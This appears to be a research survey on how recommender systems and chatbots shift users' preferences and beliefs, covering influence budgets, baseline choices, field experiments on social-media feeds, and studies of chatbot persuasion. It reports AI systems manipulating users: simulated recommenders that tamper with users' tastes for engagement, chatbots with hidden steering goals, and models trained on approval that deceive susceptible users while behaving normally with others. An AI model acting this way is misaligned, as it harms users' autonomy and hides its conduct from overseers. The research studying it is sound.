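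This removes the direct reason to change a user's preferences, but it doesn't reward the system for leaving them alone. Suppose a woman would naturally like dramatic news stories, and a month of them would make her fearful of strangers. The system gains nothing from her fear, but it will still recommend the stories if they score well by her natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues say the approach relies on such side effects usually being less harmful than influence the system is rewarded for. Farquhar and colleagues call a situation "stable" when this kind of assumption holds, and their simulated recommender system suggests that many real settings aren't.

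### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran, in a paper for a machine ethics workshop in January 2026, extend the dynamic-reward approach by limiting how much a system may change its user. They think that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they don't try to eliminate it. Their influence budget compares the user's expected preferences under a policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀. At time *t*, the gap is

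Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>π</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>π₀</sub>[θ<sub>*t*</sub>]),

where E means the expected value and *d* is some measure of distance. Here θ stands for preferences alone, because Kanwal and Tran track beliefs separately. A policy is acceptable only if:

- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, where *B* is the total budget;
- Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, where δ is a cap.

Suppose a listener rates her liking for jazz at 4 out of 10, and it would stay at 4 under the baseline. The budget is 6 and the cap is 2. One feed changes her rating to 5, 6, 6 and 5 over four weeks. The gaps are 1, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 6, so the feed is just acceptable. Another feed raises her rating to 7 in the first week, after which it returns to 4. The only gap is 3, which is within the budget but exceeds the cap, so this feed is unacceptable.

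Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but the formula limits how far those preferences are from the baseline. A third feed could move the listener straight to 6 for a week and then back to 5 for two weeks. It would also use exactly 6 points and pass, even though it would move her two points in the first week, while the acceptable feed above moved her only one. To limit speed, the designer would have to cap the change from one week to the next.

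A change also counts against the budget for as long as it lasts. If a feed raises someone's liking by one point and it stays there, the change uses another point of the budget every week, and the budget runs out after six weeks even if nothing else changes. A pupil who kept a new love of reading would therefore use more of the budget than one who soon lost it.

Comparing expected values can hide influence. If a feed has an even chance of raising the listener's liking to 8 or lowering it to 0, her expected liking is still 4, so the gap is zero and the feed would pass even with a budget of zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the whole range of possible outcomes, not only their average.

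Kanwal and Tran combine the budget with other limits, including one on worsening the user's factual errors, because they don't expect the budget to distinguish good influence from bad by itself. Another limit requires the user to endorse what happened, judged by her final preferences. On its own, that requirement would share the main weakness of final reward, but the budget limits how far the system can change her to win her approval. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline for others to settle.

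### What it means to do nothing

Both approaches need a baseline, so Carroll and colleagues assume the system has an action that amounts to doing nothing. They recognise this can be hard to define. In their clickbait example, "doing nothing" means showing ordinary news, because a site that ranked stories by readers' votes would probably do that by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

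The problem is worse for a system that people already use. Suppose Bob's feed turned him into a conspiracy theorist a year ago and, unlike the Bob in the model, he would stay one if the feed disappeared. If we define doing nothing as switching the feed off today, showing him more conspiracy theories might not count as influence, since his preferences would be the same either way. We could instead compare him with a Bob who never used the feed, and then the whole conversion counts as influence. But nobody can observe that Bob, and people who never used the feed are an imperfect guide because they may have friends who did.

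The choice of what counts as doing nothing can reverse what the system should do under a given objective. If doing nothing means switching the feed off today, natural shifts reward uses Bob's present preferences, so each new conspiracy theory scores 100 and the system should keep showing them. If doing nothing means that Bob never used the feed, the same objective uses his original preferences, and the system should stop showing them.

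A company might also say that doing nothing means leaving its product as it is. Under unanimity, any improvement would then need the approval of everyone Bob could become, including the conspiracy theorist the feed has already produced. He would veto removing the conspiracy theories, so a rule meant to protect users from unwanted influence would preserve the results of earlier influence.

Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the setting. It could be minimal intervention for some systems and a human tutor for educational software. With the tutor as baseline, software that made a pupil love maths exactly as much as a tutor would have uses none of its budget. This seems sensible only because we already think a tutor's influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran also concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when a person's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

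### Jazz in the model

Daniel, Elsa and Finley all come to love jazz, and the model can distinguish between them only through their ratings of what happened along the way. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot directly represent a preference about being influenced. Before Elsa joined the cult, she might have rated its drugs at −100. Afterwards she might rate them at 100, which would make her case look just like Bob's.

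Finley started with no particular attitude to jazz, so suppose Finley rates the first jazz video at 0 and otherwise has Bob's numbers. Over two steps, showing jazz videos scores 0 + 100 = 100, compared with 20 for doing nothing. A system that plans two steps ahead would therefore influence Finley, whereas Bob's objection was enough to prevent it from influencing him. Under real-time reward, the system loses the least reward by influencing people without firm preferences, and the experiments on choice suggest that their preferences are also the easiest to change.

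Whether the videos still influence Finley depends on the baseline. If the company switched the feed off today, Finley might lose the habit of watching but would probably go on loving jazz, because concerts and books now sustain that love. By that baseline, next week's videos influence the habit but have little effect on the love of jazz. If we instead compare Finley with someone who never used the feed, the love of jazz also counts as a result of the videos' influence.

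## Recommender systems and the choice of a comparison feed

Researchers can't observe how Finley would have turned out without the feed, but they can assign people at random to different feeds and compare the groups. Several teams have done this with thousands of users of Facebook, Instagram and X (formerly Twitter). Each team had to choose a feed as the baseline, and whether a feed looks harmful can depend on that choice.

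### How a feed changes tastes without a plan

Many companies train their recommender systems on engagement, meaning clicks, likes and viewing time. Such a system predicts which items a user will respond to, shows her those items and records what she does. Engineers then retrain the system on these records, and the cycle repeats. If seeing an item changes what she likes, the records will reflect that change too.

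Suppose a viewer starts with a one-in-ten chance of clicking any jazz or cookery video. By luck, she clicks two of the first five jazz videos and none of the cookery ones, so the system predicts that she prefers jazz and shows her more of it. The music grows familiar, and after a month she clicks three in ten jazz videos. The prediction was wrong at first, but the system made it true by acting on it. After retraining, the system may recommend jazz sooner to viewers with similar records, even though nobody at the company cares whether they like jazz.

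A recommender system's records don't include why people click. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics and the other has friends in the cover photos, but the system records the same clicks for both. Asking users would help, but Franklin and colleagues report that companies have largely dropped systems that use people's ratings, because these predict behaviour less well.

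The system in the jazz example optimises only for the next click. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to maximise engagement over weeks or months. Such a system may learn that some tastes lead to more engagement than others, perhaps because there are more videos to satisfy them or because people who have them click more.

### Simulated users whose tastes drift

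Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented tastes and items as directions on a circle, and a user got more from an item the closer it was to her own direction. All users started with tastes near 130 degrees. The researchers made users more predictable if their tastes were near 80 degrees, and much more predictable near 270, which gave a system a reason to move users towards those tastes. At each step, a user moved towards tastes that she expected the feed to satisfy, while keeping some attachment to her current ones.

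They then trained a short-sighted system and a long-horizon one to maximise engagement. They also trained a second version of each with a penalty for moving users away from two courses they considered "safe": the user keeps her initial preferences, or her preferences develop as they would if the feed showed items at random. The table gives average scores over 1,000 simulated sessions. In each column, the items that users chose are scored by a different set of preferences.

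| System | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but with items that had no value to users by their initial preferences. The short-sighted system also shifted users' preferences, though less. The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30% and greatly raised its other two scores. This shows that the penalty worked as intended, but not that the resulting tastes were better, because the researchers had trained the penalised systems to maximise the sum of these same three scores.

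Carroll and colleagues wanted companies to be able to predict such shifts before releasing a system. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to estimate how tastes would change under a new system. The estimates ranked the systems correctly, but for one long-horizon system without a penalty, the estimated total was 7.17 and the true total was 3.36. A company could therefore have used the estimates to choose the better of two systems, but if its rule was to release any system scoring above 5, it would have released this one even though its true score was too low.

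Ideally, the researchers would have compared each user with a version of her who could see everything available and fully control how her tastes developed. Nobody can measure that, so they used a random feed as a substitute. But a random feed influences people too. In the simulation, tastes drifted under it in the opposite direction from the one in which systems trained on engagement pushed them. On a real site, a random feed would also depend on what people had uploaded, so if most of the videos were about football, it would mostly show football.

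### Recommenders that tamper with their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions to increase their later engagement. Under their test, a system tampers if it ever recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its recommendations could not change anyone. This baseline is a hypothetical version of the system's training rather than of the user.

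In one simulation, a system recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five users ranged from strongly left to strongly right. Whenever a user saw an article from the opposing side, she became more likely to click articles from her own side.

The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Showing her 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to raise her chance of clicking left-wing ones to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed. Showing her those eight and then 22 left-wing articles would get an average of 17.3 clicks, 0.8 from the first group and 16.5 from the second. The number eight is invented, but the trained system did follow this kind of strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the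 session learning what she liked, then showed her mostly articles she disliked, and then returned to left-wing ones. It tampered with every user except the centrist.

Neither simulation involved real people. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing research in which contact with opposing views polarised people, and they call their version greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. These experiments are good evidence that a system can discover and exploit a weakness in its users without anyone telling it to. They don't show how many real people have such weaknesses, or whether any company's system has learned to use them.

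### Facebook and Instagram during an election

The largest field experiment took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved some consenting users from the usual feed to a chronological one, with the newest posts first, for three months. Princeton University (2023) reports about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

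According to University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, chronological order increased posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 68.8%, from an average of 2.6% of the feed to roughly 4.4%. It reduced uncivil posts by 43%, from 3.2% to about 1.8%. Participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average US user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more than the average user, which was about a fifth less than the first group.

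But Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' political knowledge, views on issues, or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Researchers from the same project removed reshared posts in one experiment and cut the number of posts from like-minded sources by about a third in another. They found no clear effect on polarisation in either.

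The experiment may have missed some of the Facebook algorithm's influence on politics, for several reasons. Three months may be too short, and many participants had used these platforms for years. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, adds that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so part of the comparison was with other companies' recommender systems. Their friends also still had the usual feed, which could affect what those friends posted. The usual feed itself changed during the experiment. In India Education Diary's *UMass Amherst-Led Team Challenges Claims About Facebook's Algorithm and Election Misinformation*, the computer scientist Chhandak Bagchi notes that Meta, which owns both platforms, made 63 emergency changes from around the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy news less visible. The algorithm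 may therefore have looked better on that measure than it would have in an ordinary month.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues tested what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both leaving an algorithmic feed and switching to one, and got different results. In the summer of 2023, they paid US users of X to use a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 1,200 had used the chronological feed before the study and about 3,760 had used the algorithmic one.

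Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also more likely to put Republican priorities such as immigration and crime first, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all these opinions moved by 0.12 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02, which was not statistically significant. The group that had started with the algorithmic feed was about three times larger, so the researchers had a better chance of detecting an effect there.

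Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow are part of the explanation. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts afterwards, compared with 8% of those who stayed with the chronological one. Posts from those accounts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. The researchers estimated that seven weeks with the algorithm raised the share of posts by conservative accounts in people's chronological feeds by 9 percentage points, or 60%. People who had used the algorithm for years had probably followed such accounts long before the experiment, so switching the algorithm off removed only part of its influence.

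This could also explain the result on Facebook, though nobody has tested it there. Another possibility is that the two groups on X were different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was the default, so the chronological users had chosen to switch away from it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics and found the same pattern, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

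The experiment is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether anyone was harmed. Someone who thinks immigration deserves more attention may be glad that the feed drew more people's attention to it.

### Feeds with fewer hostile posts

Neither switch in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment changed affective polarisation, but a study using a different comparison found an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues left X's algorithm running but used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the feed. The experiment took place in the months before the 2024 US election, with users whose feeds were at least 5% political. After about a week, the change in exposure had measurably altered how people felt about the other party.

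Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, put that effect at 2.1 degrees on a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. They compare this with an average rise in polarisation of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so the effect of a short experiment matched about three and a half years of that rise. But Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings the day after the experiment ended, and did not test whether the effect lasted.

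In a longer test, Stray and colleagues assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some of these favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from credible sources. Over six months, the alternatives together reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, though only two of the five had a statistically significant effect on polarisation by themselves. People given the alternative feeds spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

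The experiments on X compared its algorithm with different feeds, so their results could both be correct even though they seem to conflict. The algorithm did not make people more hostile towards the other party than a chronological feed did, but it did make them more hostile than a feed that showed fewer hostile posts. A chronological feed can contain plenty of hostility if the accounts someone follows are hostile. The experiments also took place in different years and with different users, which may explain some of the difference.

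### What people say they want to see

Companies often defend engagement-based feeds by saying that the feeds show people what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked this claim in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the first ten from each user's chronological feed. They showed users both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

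People liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Anger appeared in 62% of the algorithm's political tweets and 52% of the chronological ones. People felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's political tweets. These were reactions to single tweets, so they don't conflict with Guess and colleagues' finding that general attitudes stayed the same over three months.

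Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed by picking, from each person's twenty or so tweets, the ten she had most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's algorithmic feed, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Someone might therefore prefer the simulated feed if they worry about anger, but Twitter's if they worry about echo chambers.

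Stated preferences also have the same weakness as any test based on endorsement, because the influence being judged may have shaped them. A man may ask for more angry posts because he has spent years reading them.

### Why chronological order is not neutral

Chronological order is a practical comparison because it is simple and easy to check, and because European law requires the largest platforms to offer some feed that isn't based on profiling. Although no software picks the posts, the order still favours some over others. An account that posts forty times a day gets forty times as much space as one that posts once. What appears also depends on whom the user follows, and an algorithm may have influenced that choice, as the experiment on X showed.

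Whether chronological order is better or worse also depends on the measure. On Facebook, chronological order was worse for people who wanted to avoid untrustworthy sources but better for those who wanted to avoid insults. On Twitter, according to *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), the algorithm showed people less news than chronological order did, but the news came from less extreme and slightly more reliable sources.

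The wording of a result can hide the choice of baseline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) reports that Twitter's algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The comparison group was nearly two million accounts with a chronological feed. "Amplified" therefore means that posts reached more people than they would have in chronological order, though it can sound as if they reached more people than they should have. Suppose a party's posts make up 10% of a chronological feed, 20% of the algorithm's feed and 25% of a feed based on what people say they want. The algorithm doubles the party's share compared with the chronological feed, but cuts it by a fifth compared with the feed based on what people say they want.

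Different questions can call for different baselines. A company deciding whether to replace its algorithm with chronological order should compare those two. If it wants to know whether it could do better, it should compare its feed with the best alternative it can build, as Stray and colleagues did. The closest available comparison for studying what years of use have done to people may be with those who leave the platform altogether. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. But people who leave a platform also lose their friends' posts, so the result can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

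### Opinions, habits and tastes

These experiments mostly measured opinions, feelings about political parties and behaviour on the platforms. Opinions about current events often depend on beliefs. Someone who has read many posts about crime may rank it as a more important issue because she now thinks there is more of it, even though she cares about safety as much as before. In that case, only a derived preference has changed.

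Partisanship and feelings towards a party are probably closer to basic preferences, and they were harder to change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than a several-week experiment allows. Reranking hostile posts did change how warmly people felt about the other party. But a reader could feel warmer because she has stopped believing that its supporters are all extremists, which would again be a change of belief.

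Behaviour is even harder to interpret. People who spent less time on Facebook may have lost some of their taste for it, or the chronological feed may have been worse at finding posts they liked. Following a new account can show a new interest, but the account's posts can also keep shaping a person's interests after the original reason for following it has gone.

None of these experiments tested whether a feed had given anyone a new taste that lasted after they stopped using it. The simulations did track tastes directly, but these were tastes that the researchers had made up for simulated users.

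### Finley's feed

Suppose Finley joined the app and followed some school friends and a football club. A chronological feed would have shown no jazz unless one of them posted it, so compared with that feed, the recommender system accounts for nearly all of Finley's love of jazz. Now suppose Finley has since followed twenty jazz musicians. If researchers switched Finley to a chronological feed today, it would still show jazz. They would find almost no effect on Finley's love of jazz, just as Gauthier and colleagues found almost no effect when they switched the algorithm off.

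A feed based on stated preferences might also have led Finley to jazz, if it had shown Finley one of the videos and Finley had asked for more. Compared with that feed, the company's system had little influence on Finley's taste in music. But if the app had asked at two in the morning whether to play a twentieth video, Finley might have said no. So the same comparison could show a large influence on Finley's habit of watching.

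The field experiments offer more evidence about the habit than about the music. People who lost their usual feed on Facebook and Instagram spent about a fifth less time there, so a different feed might also reduce how much Finley watches. But some of those people spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead, and Finley could do the same.

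## Chatbots that persuade

A chatbot can argue, reassure, flatter and answer objections because it writes its own replies, while a recommender system chooses among items that other people have made. Researchers have tested how well chatbots persuade people in experiments with thousands of participants, and have searched real conversations for signs of harm. They have mostly measured beliefs, opinions and small actions, and seldom anything a person wants for its own sake. Those who report harm rely on some test of what counts as harm, but they don't always state it.

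### Whether a chatbot can intend to influence anyone

We usually assume that a person who manipulates someone is trying to achieve something. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) looks at what could replace this assumption when a system manipulates people without being designed to. It identifies four elements in existing definitions of manipulation: whether training rewards the influence (incentive), whether the system plans it (intent), whether the person is unaware of it (covertness), and whether it leaves the person worse off (harm).

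A system with an incentive to influence people may never act on it, perhaps because its training ended before it found a way to. A system without such an incentive can still manipulate people. The language models behind chatbots learn from text that people wrote, including novels, which contain plenty of manipulation to imitate. Carroll and colleagues point out that even an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance.

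By one definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. It implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and it doesn't excuse the designers. In one formal version, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better.

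We can apply this to the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the formal model specifies the system's goal and the effect it expects each action to have. Nobody can look these up for a language model. Suppose a chatbot tells a lonely user "I'd miss you" as she is about to log off. It may be imitating a line from love stories. Training may have rewarded such lines because users who read them stayed longer. Or the chatbot may have predicted that this line would keep this user talking. All three explanations fit the same sentence, and asking the chatbot for its reasons wouldn't show which is correct, because the same training shaped its answer.

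Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by Kenton and others that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could test for this by giving the chatbot simulated users who leave sooner when it says it would miss them. If it switched to something that made them stay, that would be evidence of planning. But a system might plan in terms that don't correspond to human concepts, and then its planning might not look like an attempt to influence anyone.

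Which explanation is true makes little difference to the lonely user, who stays up talking in every case. Intent matters more for predicting what the chatbot will do next. If engineers block the sentence, a system that was only imitating may stop, while one that was planning may find another way to keep her talking. Some definitions of manipulation don't require intent in this sense. On Klenk's definition, it could be enough that training selected the chatbot's replies because they kept people talking, whether or not the replies gave them reasons. The same applies to the software that chose Finley's videos.

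Covertness is also hard to establish. If researchers ask people whether a chatbot tried to influence them, the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't, but nagging can be open and unwelcome without being coercive. They also conclude that any choice of baseline for measuring harm involves a value judgement.

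### How far chatbots move political opinions

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They found that filling replies with factual claims mattered more than tailoring them to the listener or using a larger model. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

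*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI systems with skilled people. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a persuader. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table shows how much further their agreement moved than that of people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

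| Persuader | Preparation | Extra change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | About eight more hours, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
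| AI systems | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters had helped choose the issues and could win up to £1,000, so they had good reason to try. Their main disadvantage seems to have been that they wrote slowly. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The systems also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

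Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

This experiment measured influence by comparison with an unrelated chat, which didn't require a test of harm. But if most of the persuasion comes from factual claims, many of the changes are probably in derived preferences. Whether those changes help people depends largely on whether the claims are true. Even true claims can be manipulative in Breakey's sense if the persuader leaves out facts the listener would want.

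Hackenburg and colleagues add that whether AI persuasion leaves people better informed depends on what it replaces. A chatbot that gets a tenth of its facts wrong would be an improvement on a leaflet that gets half of its facts wrong, but not on a careful newspaper.

Most of the influence also wore off. When the researchers asked 2,782 participants about the same policies five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The opinion changes measured right after the conversation were therefore mostly temporary. The remaining 1.9 points are still notable after a single conversation, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

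Changing what people say may not change what they do, so another experiment used real money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI system raised it by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new gift. A person might give because she has learned what her money can do, because she feels sorry for the children, or because refusing would be awkward. The size of the gift doesn't show whether the chatbot gave her a reason or put her under pressure.

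### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand used a chatbot for a kind of influence that many people would welcome. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), they had believers in conspiracy theories discuss their reasons with a chatbot that argued against those reasons. The believers became less convinced, and the change lasted at least two months.

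We can call this a benefit without choosing between a person's old and new basic preferences. If a man believes doctors are hiding a cure for his illness, he may refuse a treatment that would help him. Correcting his belief helps him get well, which he already wanted. The means also look acceptable, provided the chatbot's evidence is sound.

Costello and others later reported that language models can use the same method to persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. The good conversations differ from the bad ones mainly in whether the chatbot told the truth. We might not be able to tell them apart if we looked only at how much people's beliefs moved, or at whether they were content afterwards.

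A rule that permits influence only if all of a person's possible selves approve it would work badly here, because a self committed to a mistaken belief could veto the argument that would correct it.

Correcting a belief can also change a basic preference. Someone may have found friends through a conspiracy theory and built part of his identity on seeing through official lies. If he stops believing the theory, he may also stop wanting to see those friends. Evidence that the theory is false doesn't show that he is better off without them.

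### Measuring harmful manipulation

Researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind tried to measure harm more directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm comes from the method, which undermines a person's ability to reason, and the researchers hold that it occurs even when the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when manipulation changes someone's beliefs or behaviour to her disadvantage.

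The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal of steering them towards one side, and others to one that was also told to use manipulative techniques. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side had switched sides by the end, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios.

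| Topic | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers used another language model to count manipulative techniques in the policy conversations, such as appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. These appeared in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. But the number of people who crossed over did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the two chatbots for policies or investments. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. That doesn't prove that they backfire, since the chatbot may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

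The counts of techniques are also uncertain. The model that did the counting was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but its answers matched human judgments only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap between technique and effect. In their study, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Sometimes the chatbot had a hidden aim that the researchers classed as harmful, such as making a lonely user depend on it, and sometimes one they classed as beneficial. The researchers scored the conversations using four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion, but none of the scores tracked how far people's beliefs had moved.

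So a company can't estimate how much a chatbot changes minds by counting its manipulative remarks. The remarks may still be objectionable in themselves.

The measure of outcome harm has a different weakness. Akbulut and colleagues assigned some chatbots to promote a risky fund and others to promote a safe one, and counted a shift in either direction as evidence of outcome harm. But a cautious retiree who would be harmed by moving to the risky fund would presumably benefit from moving away from it. The experiment therefore measured influence rather than harm. The researchers used influence as a proxy because causing real harm would have been unethical. They call the measure "persuasive efficacy" and acknowledge that it includes the effects of legitimate persuasion.

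The baseline cards about supplements looked like reviews from other users, and they persuaded people more than the cards on the other topics did. This may partly explain the chatbots' poor results on supplements.

The supplement task came closest to measuring a preference. People interested in sleep chose between two invented tablets. One worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning. The other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects. A woman who switched to the slower tablet may have decided that grogginess was more likely than she had realised, or she may have started to care more about having a clear head. Only the second would be a change in what she values, and we can't tell which it was from a single rating of the two tablets.

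### Value judgements handed to a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in real chatbot use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the lead researchers worked. The researchers call a conversation disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs about reality less accurate, her value judgements less authentic or her actions less in line with her values.

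Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She knows that the forest matters ecologically, but talking to a chatbot pressures her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. Her new judgement is inauthentic because it isn't true to her own values. They use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and they think each person has to discover these for herself.

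This is a test of authenticity, so it depends on which values are the user's own. The researchers couldn't tell this from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, this meant looking for users who let the chatbot answer moral questions for them. A typical severe case involved someone who repeatedly asked whether she was in the wrong, and accepted the chatbot's verdict that her partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a patient's reliance on a doctor, which can go badly but is usually no cause for alarm.

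About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for distorted value judgements was rarer, occurring in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The rates depended heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. Anthropic's own model graded the conversations. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

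The researchers also looked for evidence that the distortion had actually happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgements. They warn against taking the last result as reassurance, because they could count only cases that left signs in the same conversation.

Even with complete data, the method could miss changes in people's values. Researchers can identify a false belief while the person still holds it. Most of the users with distorted beliefs went on believing, for example, that government agents were following them, and the researchers could still count them. For value judgements, the main sign of distortion was regret, so the method depended on what the person later endorsed. Someone who has fully adopted a chatbot's values won't regret it. The method would therefore find few cases whether chatbots rarely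 changed people's values or changed them thoroughly.

### Training on users' approval

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues found that people who did so were more likely to approve of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than of conversations in general. Most users never rate anything, so these results may not represent all users. The researchers suggest that people's immediate reactions may conflict with their longer-term interests, but also allow that many people may simply like to defer to someone else.

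These ratings matter more if a company uses them for training. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system trained to win human approval has an incentive to get it by any means, including manipulation. They suggest this may be why chatbots so often sound authoritative when they are wrong. People who can't check an answer may reward a confident tone, and training then produces more of it.

Marcus Williams and others tested the idea on simulated users in 2024. They trained language models to earn these users' approval, and made some users easier to win over by harmful means than others. The models learned to identify the susceptible users and manipulated or deceived them, while behaving normally with the rest.

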